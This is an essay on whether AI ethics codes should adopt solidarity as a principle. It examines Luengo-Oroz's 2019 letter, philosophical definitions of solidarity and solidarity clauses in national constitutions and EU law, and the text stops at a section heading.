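# Solidarity in AI ethics: its place in constitutions, its absence from ethics codes, and what a solidarity principle would require

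## The claim that AI ethics codes leave out solidarity

Solidarity is the readiness, or the duty, to take on burdens for others with whom one shares a bond, expecting that they would do the same. Healthy members of a public health fund practise it when their contributions pay for the treatment of sick members. Many national constitutions and European Union law name solidarity as a value. Ethics codes for artificial intelligence (AI) rarely mention it, and some researchers have argued that they should include it. Whether these researchers are right depends a good deal on what the codes are for.

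### Codes, laws and constitutions

An AI ethics code is a document in which a government, company or other body states principles for building or using AI, usually without legal force. Google and the German software company SAP each published one in 2018. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, collected 84 such documents, 88% of which had appeared after 2016. Companies had written 19 of them and government agencies 18. Most of the others came from universities, professional associations, non-profit organisations and international bodies, and one came from a federation of trade unions. The United States and the United Kingdom together accounted for 34, while no country in Africa or South America had issued one on its own. Of the 84 documents, 24 address only the issuer's own members, staff or similar groups, and 27 address several audiences. The audience matters because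 a code for a company's engineers can only cover things that engineers are able to do.

A principle in such a code is a general standard, such as transparency, from which more specific requirements should follow. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, describes how high-level principles are turned into mid-level norms and then into low-level requirements. For example, the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by a group of outside experts, include under transparency, one of their seven headings, the norm that people should know when they are interacting with an AI system. A bank with a chatbot might turn that norm into a notice at the top of the chat window. In 2020 the same experts added a checklist for developers, who build AI systems, and deployers, the organisations that use them. Each step requires someone to make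 a decision, such as whether a notice is enough. In Mittelstadt's view, wide agreement on the principle does not justify that decision, which needs its own reasons.

Much of the vocabulary of AI ethics codes comes from medical ethics, where principlism gave doctors and ethics committees a common language for hard cases based on four principles: autonomy, beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. In *AI4People*, Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018) compared six existing sets of AI principles, 47 principles in all, and found that the same four headings fitted them well. They added a fifth, explicability, which covers both whether people can understand a system and whether someone is accountable for it. Justice, usually called fairness in AI codes, and autonomy come up constantly in arguments about solidarity. Fairness means treating like cases alike and unlike cases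 in proportion to their difference. Autonomy is a person's ability to decide about their own life and data without manipulation or coercion.

A law binds everyone within its scope, whether or not they signed up to it, and a court or regulator can act on a breach. A company that ignores its own ethics code mostly risks its reputation. The European Union's AI Act is a binding law, and *Recital 27*, part of its explanatory text, distinguishes the Act's requirements from the seven headings of the 2019 guidelines, which it calls "non-binding ethical principles" and recommends as a basis for voluntary codes of conduct. People disagree about whether it is good that codes are non-binding. Floridi and colleagues see the law as a minimum that ethics goes beyond, just as playing a game well takes more than following the rules. Mittelstadt is more suspicious, because a company's promise to regulate itself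 also gives policy-makers a reason not to regulate.

A constitution stands above ordinary law. It sets up the institutions of a state, limits what they may do, and often names the values they should serve. In *Imagining the AI We Want*, Tan draws on research on internet governance to describe how norms can reach that level. A group agrees on them, they become law, and in time they acquire constitutional character. Most AI codes are at the first stage. The proposal to add solidarity works in the opposite direction, since drafters of codes would adopt a value that already has constitutional rank in many places.

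### The letter of 2019

Miguel Luengo-Oroz made that proposal in a one-page letter, *Solidarity should be a core ethical principle of AI*, which the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence* published online in October 2019. He worked at United Nations Global Pulse, the UN Secretary-General's innovation lab, and had been its chief data scientist, according to the biographical note *Miguel Luengo-Oroz, Ph.D*. His teams applied data to problems such as epidemics, food security and migration. That background shows in his concern with how AI will affect humanity as a whole, including people who never use it, whereas most writers of codes think about a product's users.

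Luengo-Oroz defines solidarity in AI as sharing the prosperity that AI creates, through some way of redistributing productivity gains, and sharing the burdens, so that AI does not increase inequality and "nobody is left behind". His definition also includes assessing the long-term implications of AI systems before anyone develops or deploys them. *Solidarity should be a core ethical principle of Artificial Intelligence* (Luengo-Oroz, 2019), a longer draft of the letter, says the purpose of this assessment is to prevent any group of people from becoming irrelevant because of AI. The printed definition omits this purpose. The concern comes from the writer Yuval Noah Harari, who argues that just as industrialisation created a working class, AI might create an "unworking" class whose labour nobody needs.

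In the draft, Luengo-Oroz also explains why he thought the existing codes would not help. Most of them aimed at trustworthy AI, which he understood as AI that works as it should. But a system can work as it should and still automate millions of people's jobs or guide a weapon that kills civilians. A health insurer can use a system's correct prediction of a deadly cancer to refuse cover. He thought even the European principles, which he called probably the most humanistic so far, might not reduce the longer-term risk.

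Neither part of the definition quite matches solidarity in the ordinary sense. The sharing part includes the burdens but not much of the bond between people. Luengo-Oroz wants the sharing to include all of humanity, but he does not say what ties an investor in an AI company to a translator in another country who has lost her work, except that both are human. The assessment part looks more like prudence, since a company could study the long-term effects of its product carefully and then keep all of the profits. The purpose clause in the draft may connect the two parts, because people have to find out who will lose before they can share the loss. Luengo-Oroz meant the parts to go together. In the interview published as Ashoka's *AI, Solidarity and the Future of Humanity*, he repeated both and described solidarity as something that "lives in the present" and is also strategic thinking about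 the future.

To make his case, Luengo-Oroz wrote that solidarity appears in more than 30% of the world's constitutions but in only 6 of the 84 codes that Jobin and colleagues had reviewed. He found this surprising for a value at the heart of peaceful societies. He added that understandings of the word differ. The Montreal Declaration, a Canadian code, asks for AI systems that are compatible with maintaining the bonds of solidarity among people. This demand about relationships is quite different from his own concern with who gets the money.

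### The argument in four premises

A one-page letter has no room for a careful derivation, and Luengo-Oroz did not attempt one. Spelled out, the case for a solidarity principle goes something like this:

1. Solidarity is a basic value in many constitutions.
2. AI ethics codes mostly omit it.
3. Fairness and autonomy do not already cover it.
4. A solidarity principle can have enough content that someone could follow it or breach it.

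Therefore, AI ethics codes should include solidarity.

The first two premises are explicit in the letter. The draft's complaint about trustworthy AI relies on something like the third. The concrete proposals in both versions (royalties for people whose data trained a model, taxes on automation, openly released models) are a kind of evidence for the fourth.

A somewhat lower count of constitutions that mention solidarity would not defeat the premise about constitutions. The premise would suffer more if judges never used these passages to decide anything, or if "solidarity" meant social insurance in one constitution and national unity in the next, because then many states would share a word but not a value. Even then, the argument could survive in a weaker form, since a value might belong in AI codes even if no constitution mentions it. The constitutions provide some evidence that many societies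 counted solidarity among their basic commitments when they wrote them down.

AI ethics codes may contain solidarity under other names, in which case the claim that they omit it would fail. Jobin and colleagues filed "inclusion", "equity" and "access and distribution" under justice and fairness, and kept only "solidarity", "social security" and "cohesion" for solidarity. A code requiring a wide distribution of AI's benefits could therefore count toward fairness but not solidarity. Long-term assessment can also appear under another name. The guidelines that the European Commission published in April 2019, half a year before the letter, already state that AI systems should benefit "all human beings, including future generations", under the heading of societal and environmental well-being. Floridi and colleagues call for "intergenerational solidarity" between people who lose from AI today and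 people who gain from it tomorrow, but they do so in a passage on jobs, outside their list of principles.

Newer codes could also have closed the gap. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) repeats the claim that AI ethics frameworks do not represent solidarity well, but its source is Luengo-Oroz, so it rests on the same 2019 count and not on a new review of the codes. A better test is the sample in *Worldwide AI ethics* (2023), for which Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues reviewed 200 documents from 37 countries and included solidarity among the principles they looked for.

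Most of the philosophical difficulty lies in the claim that solidarity adds something to fairness and autonomy. Suppose the insurer discussed earlier refuses to cover a woman because an accurate system predicts that she will develop cancer. If it refuses everyone with the same prognosis, it treats like cases alike, and if she agreed to the use of her data, her autonomy is arguably intact. A believer in solidarity will still object that the other members of the fund ought to bear her costs. A believer in fairness can answer that fairness also supports covering her, because the insurer should have compared people by their need for insurance, which she shares with everybody else. The rule of treating like cases alike "commands assent and settles nothing", as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) puts it, because the question is which likenesses matter.

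If fairness can be interpreted this broadly, a separate principle of solidarity may be unnecessary. *Using Edge Cases to Disentangle Fairness and Solidarity in AI Ethics* (2021) concedes that the two lead to nearly the same outcome in most situations, but argues that they can diverge. This premise would therefore fail if nobody could produce a realistic case in which a person follows fairness and autonomy, both reasonably interpreted, yet does something that solidarity forbids.

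Mittelstadt complains that commitments to "fair" AI, or to AI that respects "human dignity", are too vague to guide action and hide political disagreements that emerge only when somebody tries to apply them. A commitment to solidarity could easily have the same faults. According to *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, putting solidarity into practice requires developers to be aware that they are part of society, along with their industry peers and users. It is hard to say what would breach this requirement. The premise would fail if every attempt to define solidarity produced either a similarly vague formula or contradictory requirements. Adding another vague principle would not improve the codes, even though Mittelstadt's complaint applies equally to fairness, which nobody proposes to remove.

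### From states to technology

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion depends on an unstated assumption that a value suited to states also suits ethics codes for technology. Constitutions contain much that nobody would put in such a code. Many proclaim national sovereignty, for example, but a company that makes translation software would not need to include it in its ethics code.

The literature on fairness contains a version of this doubt. The philosopher John Rawls meant his principles of justice for the basic structure of society, the major institutions that distribute rights, duties and advantages. *Developing a Philosophical Framework for Fair Machine Learning* (2022) criticises researchers who borrow such principles for machine learning, arguing that they need principles designed for individual actions and local contexts. The same objection could apply to borrowing solidarity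 from a constitution. *What do we teach to engineering students* (2024) offers a possible reply by counting technology as part of the basic structure, because it shapes markets, laws and even the family. This seems right for a system that screens most of a country's job applicants but is much less convincing for an app that sorts holiday photographs, and codes typically cover both.

*Designing for Human Rights in AI* (2020) derives requirements for designers from the "Solidarity" part of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which speaks of combating social exclusion and ensuring a decent existence for people without sufficient resources. Under these requirements, people who depend on an automated decision should be able to present their own circumstances, get a justification they can understand and contest the result. Where possible, AI should assist workers and not replace them. A constitutional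 value can therefore yield instructions for technology. But the requirements about automated decisions closely resemble requirements of autonomy, and the paper itself notes the overlap with its treatment of freedom. Translating solidarity into requirements like these makes it harder to argue that autonomy does not already cover it. The requirement about jobs is a better candidate for something that autonomy leaves out.

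A legislature can tax every firm in an industry at once, but a single company that pledged to redistribute its gains would bear a cost that its competitors escape. Mittelstadt also notes that companies owe their principal duties to their shareholders. He argues that in medicine, the shared aim of helping the patient encourages solidarity between doctors and patients, and that AI development may not have an equivalent. The argument for including solidarity in ethics codes might therefore apply to governments' codes but not to companies'.

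## What solidarity means

Every month, a healthy warehouse worker pays a share of her wage into a public health fund. The share depends on her income, so a colleague with diabetes who earns the same pays the same. Most of her money goes to treating people she will never meet. Many people would call this solidarity, but philosophers who have tried to define the word disagree about whether it qualifies, so it is a useful test of their definitions.

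Solidarity is fairly easy to distinguish from charity, altruism and loyalty, because the people involved share a bond and expect that the others would do the same. It is harder to distinguish from exchange.

### Charity, altruism, loyalty and exchange

In charity, one side gives and the other receives. The French socialist Pierre Leroux complained in 1840 that Christian charity rests on pity, and therefore on inequality. Sangiovanni (2023), in *Solidarity*, gives the example of a London Marathon runner who sacrificed his own time to help an exhausted competitor across the finish line. Sangiovanni counts this as solidarity because both men were struggling to finish the same race. If a spectator had climbed the barrier and given the same help, it would have been charity or aid.

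Unlike solidarity, altruism doesn't require a bond between the person helping and the person being helped. An altruist might send money to a hospital on another continent because it would do the patients good. The warehouse worker, by contrast, pays for fellow members of her fund, who would pay for her if she fell ill.

Loyalty involves a bond, but usually with particular people. Someone who loves his wife would not accept her identical twin as a replacement, even if the twin had all the same qualities. The worker's contribution, by contrast, goes to whoever in the fund is sick this month. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Solidarity in Social and Political Philosophy* (2023), defenders of the concept also point out that solidarity aims to overcome some obstacle or adversity, while friendships and families need no purpose beyond themselves.

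Exchange is harder to separate from solidarity, because solidarity includes an expectation about what others would do. Suppose the worker's treatment will cost 1,000 euros in an average year and she contributes 3,000. Part of her contribution buys cover for herself, and she might reasonably pay somewhat more than 1,000 for the security. Another part may come back to her in old age. But she also contributes to the treatment of a member with a severe illness from birth, who will probably never pay in what he takes out. In Sangiovanni's view, a standing disposition to share one another's fate is enough for reciprocity in solidarity, and people need not return every favour or contribute equally. The worker can therefore expect that the sick member would contribute if he were in her position, even though she knows he never will be.

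### From Roman debtors to Catholic teaching

The word "solidarity" comes from a Roman rule about debt. Several people could take on an obligation *in solidum*, which made each liable for the whole amount. If three merchants borrowed 900 coins and two fled, the third owed all 900. *Claims to 'Solidarity'* points out that this arrangement also helped the debtors, because each stood in for the others and they could bargain as a group for things none of them could have obtained alone. Labour unions later relied on the same mechanism.

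The legal term survived in the French civil code, and in the early nineteenth century French writers began to apply it to society as a whole. They worried that markets and industry were weakening the ties of family, church and guild, and wanted to know what could hold strangers together instead.

The sociologist Émile Durkheim distinguished two kinds of solidarity in *The Division of Labour in Society* (1893). Mechanical solidarity holds together societies whose members live and think alike, and who stay alike by punishing anyone who breaks the common norms. Organic solidarity develops where people do different jobs and depend on one another, like the organs of a body. Durkheim thought dependence was not enough, because workers lose sight of their place in the whole when they repeat one movement all day, feel exploited or have too little to do. In 1902 he proposed professional bodies in which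 employers and employees would regulate wages and working conditions together, since he considered the state too remote to do so. The warehouse worker's fund fits the organic kind better. She may have nothing in common with the retired opera singer whose hip operation she helps to pay for, except that each has relied on the work of people like the other.

Léon Bourgeois, who was prime minister of France in 1895 and 1896, drew a moral conclusion from this dependence. In his pamphlet *Solidarité* (1896), he argued that people have a debt to society because they owe almost everything they gain from their talents to earlier generations, who built up knowledge and institutions, and to contemporaries, who maintain them. To work out the size of the debt, he imagined a "quasi-contract" containing the terms people would have accepted if they had discussed them beforehand, freely and as equals. He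 thought they would have chosen more protection for the needy but kept private property and advancement by merit. In practice this meant progressive taxes and insurance against sickness, unemployment and old age. If Bourgeois is right, the worker's contribution to the sick repays a debt rather than being a gift.

In the labour movement, solidarity was always directed against an opponent, usually employers. Workers showed it to one another by, for instance, not crossing a picket line. Karl Marx, speaking in Amsterdam in 1872, called it the basic principle of the International, an association of workers' organisations from many countries. He blamed the fall of the Paris Commune, the revolutionary government of 1871, on the lack of uprisings in Berlin, Madrid and other cities. This solidarity crossed national borders but excluded employers, whom Durkheim wanted to include.

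The Catholic Church took up the idea partly in response to socialism. In a 1987 encyclical, Pope John Paul II described solidarity as "a firm and persevering determination to commit oneself to the common good", which he contrasted with vague compassion. Like Bourgeois, he derived it from the fact that people depend on one another. But some Catholic writers used the word for something closer to charity. Józef Tischner, whose thought influenced the Polish trade union Solidarity, gave the example of the Good Samaritan, who helps a wounded stranger and expects nothing in return. Kevin Considine, explaining the Catholic idea in *What is solidarity?* (2025), tells of his young son, who fasts for part of Ramadan each year to support a Muslim friend. Sangiovanni thinks that the Christian habit of conflating charity with solidarity explains why people now use "solidarity" for almost any kind of generous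 support, a usage he objects to.

### What the modern accounts require

Philosophers often distinguish solidarity *among* the members of a group from solidarity *with* people outside it. Much of the disagreement between modern accounts is about which of the two is genuine solidarity.

For Sangiovanni, solidarity is a form of joint action among equals. It begins when people identify with one another on the basis of a role, a cause, a condition, a set of experiences or a way of life. They act in solidarity if, as a result:

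1. each intends to do their part in overcoming some significant adversity by pursuing a more immediate goal together;
2. each is committed to both aims, and to not bypassing the will of the others, for example by coercing or deceiving them;
3. each is committed to sharing the others' fate in matters relevant to those aims;
4. they trust one another to do all of this.

Passengers escaping a crashed train act in solidarity if they identify with one another because of their predicament, intend to get everybody out, accept serious risks for one another and trust the others to do the same. If each passenger only wants to get out, and they merely avoid tripping over each other on the way to the exit, they are coordinating. Solidarity does not require a good aim. Members of the Mafia can be in solidarity too, and Sangiovanni treats whether they should be as a separate question.

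The health fund can meet these conditions if its members identify with one another as citizens. Sangiovanni argues that citizens can see themselves as jointly creating their institutions, whatever their culture or religion, and that illness is one of the adversities they have to overcome together. So the worker acts in solidarity if she regards her contribution as her part in something citizens do for each other, but not if the money is deducted from her wages without her noticing. Sangiovanni denies that an institution can be solidarity, so the fund is at most a product or an expression of it.

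He also asks why anyone should join in, and his answer is a problem for those who want a solidarity principle. Citizens who identify with a common project but leave the work to others are free-riding, so the moral pressure on them comes from fairness. Identification matters because it helps explain why they benefit from the project. If that is right, solidarity defines the group of people who cooperate, but most of their obligation to contribute comes from fairness.

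In *Political Solidarity*, Scholz limits political solidarity to movements against injustice, oppression or tyranny. Earthquake survivors may form strong bonds, but these are not political solidarity, because nobody has wronged them. Scholz also thinks that solidarity in general involves positive moral obligations, so white supremacists who help one another are not in solidarity. On this account, the worker's monthly payment is not political solidarity, since her fellow members' illnesses are usually not caused by injustice. It belongs under civic solidarity, which Scholz treats separately and other writers associate with the welfare state. The worker would be acting in political solidarity if insurers had been turning away people with diabetes and she had joined a campaign to make them stop.

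Avery Kolers, in *A Moral Theory of Solidarity* (2016), takes solidarity *with* others as the model. A person in solidarity with a group that suffers injustice defers to that group about what to do. His example is heterosexual people who support same-sex marriage. When they act in solidarity, they do so because gay and lesbian people consider it an important goal, not because they want such marriages themselves. One reason to defer is that privileged allies tend to take over a movement and impose their own priorities on it. Another is respect for the people who have most at stake.

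The warehouse worker would meet Kolers's definition only in unusual conditions, for example if the fund had long neglected patients with a particular disability and she supported whatever changes they asked for, even though she would have spent the money differently. Ordinary contributions involve no deference. Sangiovanni objects that Kolers makes it hard to understand solidarity among women as women or among Black people as Black people, since the members of such groups decide together and do not take orders from "the group". He also doubts that allies should follow a group whatever it decides. People who support gay rights mostly do so because they share the aim of ending oppression, and they defer to others about how to achieve it. These objections to the definition seem right, but Kolers's warning about allies still applies, because a healthy majority that runs a fund for the sick could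 easily become convinced that it knows what the sick need.

Barbara Prainsack and Alena Buyx developed an account for medicine and public health that fits the fund better than any of the others. They define solidarity as accepting costs, whether in money, time or effort, to assist others whom one recognises as similar to oneself in a relevant respect. In *Reflections on the Draft Principles for Embedding Solidarity*, West-Oram (2026) uses their phrase "carrying costs" to argue that sympathy alone is not enough. Prainsack and Buyx distinguish three levels of solidarity: between individuals, as a common practice within a group, and in institutions, where contracts or laws set out who contributes what. The fund belongs to the institutional level, and the worker and the patients are similar in that they can all fall ill. On this account, the worker does not have to take part in a joint struggle,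 and nobody needs to have suffered an injustice.

An account this broad counts too many acts as solidarity. Sangiovanni raises this problem against a similar proposal by the philosopher Philippe Van Parijs, who holds that people act out of solidarity when they help someone because "I could have been you". By that definition, a traveller who returns another traveller's lost wallet would be acting out of solidarity. So would many people who give to charity, because people very often give when they think they could have been in the beggar's place.

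Solidarity might also consist in sharing other people's fate even when this does not help them. As a girl, the French philosopher Simone Weil stopped eating sugar because the soldiers at the front had none. Zhao (2019), in *Solidarity, Fate-Sharing, and Community*, argues that acting in solidarity does not require an intention to advance a shared goal, which makes room for cases like hers. The fast of Considine's son is similar, except that the friend knew about it. Both cases look like solidarity, and Sangiovanni's account has trouble with Weil's because she did nothing together with the soldiers. But she took on a hardship like theirs without easing the soldiers' own. A worker who refused painkillers out of sympathy with hospital patients would share their fate in the same way, and the fund would be no better off. If solidarity is to guide institutions, the kind that transfers burdens is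 more relevant.

### Awareness, feeling and compulsion

Catharina Rudschies, who has studied whether designers of AI systems could follow a solidarity principle, looked for a common core in the many definitions of solidarity from philosophy, sociology, psychology and other fields, and arrived at five elements.

- **Relation.** Solidarity exists between people, or between a person and a community. The worker has such a relation with the other members of her fund.
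- **Connecting ground.** Something has to link them, such as a common identity, a goal or mutual dependence. In the fund, it is dependence on each other's contributions.
- **Awareness.** People must know about the link and recognise it as significant for themselves. The worker has to think of the members as "we".
- **Motivation.** Following the philosopher Axel Honneth, Rudschies holds that people act in solidarity when they respect each other's rights and value each other's contributions. The worker would lose her reason to pay if the other members held her in contempt.
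- **Duty.** Members owe each other a fair share of the costs, and those who are better off may have to carry more. This is why the worker's contribution depends on her income and not on her health.

The list helps locate the disagreements. Kolers, for example, does not require mutual recognition, because the ally defers to the group and the group owes no deference in return. For Rudschies, the first three elements describe a social practice and the last two are its normative side. She requires both awareness and mutual recognition, so she and Sangiovanni agree that an absent-minded contributor is not in solidarity with anyone.

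This awareness need not involve affection, however. Sangiovanni argues that solidarity cannot be an emotion because emotions come and go while people continue to act together. A striker may be frightened one day and bored the next without leaving the strike. Feeling does have an earlier role in his account, because identifying with other people includes some sympathy for their situation. The worker in the fund can therefore find most of her fellow members irritating, as long as she cares how they fare when they are ill.

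Compulsion is a more serious problem, because public health funds usually give people no choice about contributing. Sangiovanni allows coercion only when all participants intend it as a way of assuring each other that everyone will do their part. A worker might vote for compulsory contributions because she is willing to pay but does not want to be the only one, and knows she would be tempted to skip a payment in a tight month. Her payment still counts as solidarity even though the law would enforce it.

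Suppose that her colleague voted against the fund and would leave it if he could. His money pays for the same operations, but he is not acting in solidarity. If Sangiovanni's condition has to hold for all participants, one such colleague is enough for a fund to fail it, and no national health fund could meet it. A more workable reading is that the members who support the rule act in solidarity with one another and make the others comply. The colleague is less of a problem for Bourgeois, since people may have to pay their debts whether they want to or not.

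This is why it helps to define solidarity as a readiness *or* a duty. The reluctant colleague lacks the readiness, but he may still have the duty, and a law can make him fulfil it. A constitution or an ethics code can mostly demand only the duty, because no one can order people to identify with each other.

### Outsiders and dissenters

A fund that covers only its members may exclude someone who does the same work, such as a warehouse worker without residence papers. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler's general objection to special relationships applies here. Members of a group already enjoy the benefits of belonging to it. If they also owe each other priority, they owe less to outsiders than before, and the outsiders may be worse off to begin with. Special relationships can therefore work like "moral tax shelters". West-Oram gives the larger example of rich countries stockpiling vaccines for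 their own populations during the COVID-19 pandemic, which reduced the supply for poorer ones. He suggests calling this exclusionary solidarity, to give people a word for criticising it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects several replies. One is that solidarity typically unites people who suffer from injustice, and they are hardly avoiding their duties to those worse off. This works for a strike by badly paid cleaners but not for a rich country's health fund. Another reply compares solidarity with the duties of a lawyer, who favours her own client because a system in which every defendant has a lawyer serves justice overall. The comparison is a good one, and it suggests that favouring one's own members is acceptable if somebody else is looking after the others. In the warehouse, nobody is looking after the man without papers.

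The most convincing reply is that general requirements of justice limit duties of solidarity. Members may do more for each other than for outsiders, as long as they do not wrong the outsiders. But this reply implies that solidarity does not contain its own limits, so a code that consisted only of a solidarity principle would provide no grounds for objecting to vaccine hoarding.

The other traditional worry concerns the people inside the group. In 1989 the political theorist Judith Shklar warned against "ideologies of solidarity" because they appeal to people who find liberalism emotionally unsatisfying, some of whom had gone on to create cruel and oppressive regimes. Identifying with others means treating some similarity as important, and somebody has to decide which one. Feminist writers have argued that attempts to base sisterhood on women's common experience often took the experience of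 white, middle-class women as the standard. In Durkheim's mechanical solidarity, the group stays together by punishing deviation, so pressure to conform is part of how it works.

Defenders answer that liberals need solidarity too, because people who stand up to a powerful government are more likely to succeed, and less likely to be afraid, if they do it together. They add that solidarity does not require a common way of life. Tommie Shelby bases Black solidarity on the experience of racism rather than on a common culture, so people can join without agreeing about what Black culture is. Sangiovanni allows for deep disagreement even within a movement. In 2020 a group of Black Lives Matter activists, the BLM10, broke with the movement's umbrella organisation because they thought it was too centralised and not open enough about its money. Sangiovanni thinks the two sides could still be in solidarity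 if they saw themselves as working against racism together and would support each other in a crisis.

These answers deal quite well with conformity of belief, but in a health fund, conformity is more likely to concern conduct. Members who pay for one another's treatment have an interest in whether the others smoke, drink or climb without a rope, and may start to demand that they stop, even if the members share no common culture. The fund can resist this pressure by covering everyone regardless of how they live, but then the careful members have to accept that they are paying for the careless ones.

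### Whether the group can include everyone

Whether solidarity can extend to all of humanity depends on which parts of the definition one treats as essential. If only the bond matters, it can, because everyone is mortal and can suffer, which Catholic teaching has long treated as a sufficient ground. Durkheim's and Bourgeois's ground also extends widely, since the division of labour now crosses national borders, as Durkheim already noticed. Sceptics reply that "solidarity" then means something different. Sangiovanni quotes the philosopher Derpmann, who denies that one distinct concept could cover humankind, the oppressed, a revolutionary army and a football club equally well.

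Scholz's book discusses the prospects for a worldwide movement against an injustice, which she considers possible in principle. But the movement would include all of humanity only if the people responsible for the injustice joined it. Sangiovanni sets no upper limit on the size of a group, but he requires its members to act together. He describes people in a rich country sending money to earthquake survivors abroad as humanitarian aid. If they protest against their government's treatment of refugees, that may be what he calls latent solidarity, but only if the protesters leave room for refugees to take part wherever they can, and the refugees welcome the protest and do what they can to coordinate with it.

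People who work in global health seem to use a similar standard. Atuire, Afful and colleagues (2026), in *Perspectives on Solidarity Principles for Global Health*, report on 75 interviews with funders, researchers and others in the field. The core characteristics they identified were shared goals based on moral responsibility and interdependence, action that often involves risk or sacrifice, and real changes in living conditions and in who holds power. A donation that leaves the donor in charge would not meet the last of these. The interviews show what people in the field mean by solidarity, but not that global solidarity of this kind is common. The project began because its organisers thought much of the talk about solidarity in global health was rhetoric.

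Suppose that the warehouse worker's government adds one euro a month to her contribution and sends it to clinics in Malawi. She and the patients there have a bond, at least as human beings who can fall ill. But the Malawians have no say in how the scheme works, and no institution exists through which they would help her if their positions were reversed. Her euro is therefore aid, and it would become something more like solidarity if both countries belonged to a common fund, contributed according to their means and decided together how to spend the money. Global solidarity is possible in principle, but it needs institutions that mostly do not exist yet, so for now appeals to it are largely appeals to build them.

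The same distinction applies to Luengo-Oroz's wish to share the gains from AI with all of humanity. If an AI company trained its model on the work of a translator abroad and its product has replaced her, she and an investor in the company have more in common than being human. Bourgeois would say that the investor has profited from her work and is in her debt. A farmer who grows food for her own village and has never written anything a model could learn from has a weaker claim of this kind, even though she may need the money more.

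## Solidarity in national constitutions and European law

The case for a solidarity principle begins with the premise that many constitutions treat solidarity as a basic value, and the support for that premise is mostly one number. Luengo-Oroz originally wrote that solidarity is present in "more than one third" of the world's constitutions, while the printed letter, *Solidarity should be a core ethical principle of AI*, has "more than 30%". With about 194 constitutions in force, that is a difference between roughly 65 and 58 of them, which hardly matters compared with what a constitution has to contain to be counted.

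### What the count measures

The letter takes its figure from *Inferring mechanisms for global constitutional progress*, in which Rutherford, Lupu and colleagues studied whether states adopt constitutional provisions in a typical order. They used 234 questions from the Comparative Constitutions Project, an academic database, to rank provisions by how early states tend to adopt them. A legislature ranks first and a mention of education eighth. Solidarity ranks 103rd, just ahead of equality between the sexes, and protection of the environment ranks 175th.

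The survey question behind the solidarity entry is whether the constitution refers to "fraternity" or "solidarity", and one mention anywhere is enough. Constitute's public page for the topic, *Reference to fraternity/solidarity*, lists it under "Principles and Symbols" and notes that the reference often appears in a preamble. India's constitution qualifies because its preamble promises fraternity, and Benin's because the national motto begins with the word. Denmark's gives people who cannot support themselves a right to public assistance, but it does not qualify because it uses neither word. According to the Comparative Constitutions Project's *About Constitute*, the site tags passages by subject "no matter how they are worded". That works for a topic like health care, but the solidarity topic is defined by two words, so a passage must use one of them to be tagged.

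A constitution's mention of solidarity can amount to little, as examples from Latin America show. *Los sentidos normativos de la solidaridad en el nuevo constitucionalismo latinoamericano* (Henríquez Viñas and Ragone, 2026) lists 17 constitutions in the region that mention solidarity. For eight of them, it cites only one article each. That article is about education in Mexico, Panama, Paraguay and Peru, foreign relations in Guatemala and Honduras, water in Uruguay, and sharing out tax revenue in Argentina. The survey counts each of these constitutions the same as Colombia's, which mentions solidarity in ten provisions. The list also omits Brazil, perhaps because the paper did not count the adjective in Article 3 of the Brazilian constitution, which makes building a "free, just and solidary society" an objective of the republic.

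Luengo-Oroz compares the 30% of constitutions with 6 of 84 AI ethics codes, or 7%, but the two figures rest on different search terms. The review of the codes covered solidarity, social security and cohesion, while the constitutional survey covers solidarity and fraternity. A constitution is also much longer than a typical code and deals with schools, taxes and foreign policy, so the word is more likely to appear in it. A fairer comparison would include only constitutions that name solidarity as a founding value or a general duty, and their share must be well below the share with any mention.

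The figure is also getting old. The Comparative Constitutions Project added six new constitutions and 31 amended texts to its site in August 2026 alone, although changes on this scale probably shift the share by only a few percentage points.

### The roles a clause can play

A solidarity clause is a passage in a constitution or treaty that names solidarity as a value, a duty or a basis for rights. Some clauses set rules for regions or states rather than for people.

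As a **value**, solidarity usually appears in a preamble or in the definition of the state. Article 4 of the Romanian constitution founds the state on the unity of the people and the solidarity of its citizens. Poland's preamble refers to an obligation of solidarity with others, and its Article 20 makes solidarity between employers, workers and other social partners one of the bases of the economy. Article 8 of Bolivia's constitution lists solidarity among about 18 values, including harmony, balance and transparency, a list so broad that a judge could find support in it for almost any decision.

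Other clauses make solidarity a duty of individuals. Article 2 of the Italian constitution guarantees the inviolable rights of the person and also requires everyone to fulfil duties of "political, economic and social solidarity". Article 1 of Colombia's constitution founds the republic partly on the solidarity of its people, and Article 95 requires everyone to respond "with humanitarian actions" when another person's life or health is in danger. The Colombian duty is more useful in court than the Italian one, because one can imagine someone breaching it.

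As a **ground of social rights**, solidarity explains who pays for them. Colombia's constitution requires social security and health care to follow the principles of efficiency, universality and solidarity, and Hungary's solidarity clause concerns pensions. The best-known example is Title IV of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, headed "Solidarity". Its twelve articles cover collective bargaining, unjustified dismissal, child labour, social security and health care, but also consumer protection and the environment. The Charter does not explain what they have in common. Some contain "principles" rather than rights, and courts may use such principles only to interpret or review the laws and other measures that implement them.

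Finally, solidarity can be a **rule between regions or states**. In Spain it governs relations between the autonomous communities. Article 87 of the French constitution applies it to relations among French-speaking countries. The most exact clause is Article 104a of the German constitution, which divides the bill if the EU makes Germany pay back money because of errors in several of its states, the *Länder*. The federation pays 15 percent, the *Länder* that made the errors pay 50 percent in proportion to the funds they received, and all the *Länder* together pay the remaining 35 percent. This resembles the Roman rule that made each debtor liable for the others, but it caps what the *Länder* that made no errors have to pay.

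Henríquez Viñas and Ragone trace these roles to different periods. In their account, liberal constitutions had no principle of solidarity. It first appeared in the social constitutions written around and after the First World War, such as Mexico's (1917) and Germany's (1919), whose drafters hoped to overcome inequality. After 1945, the Italian and German constitutions gave it the more modest aim of correcting inequalities between classes and regions. The constitutions of Venezuela, Ecuador and Bolivia, adopted between 1999 and 2009, returned to the more ambitious aim of overcoming inequality.

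So the worry that states share the word but not the value is partly justified. Solidarity means national unity in Romania, pensions in Hungary and a formula for dividing costs in Germany. Most of the clauses require some members of a community to bear burdens for others, but the Romanian one does not.

### A mother with polio

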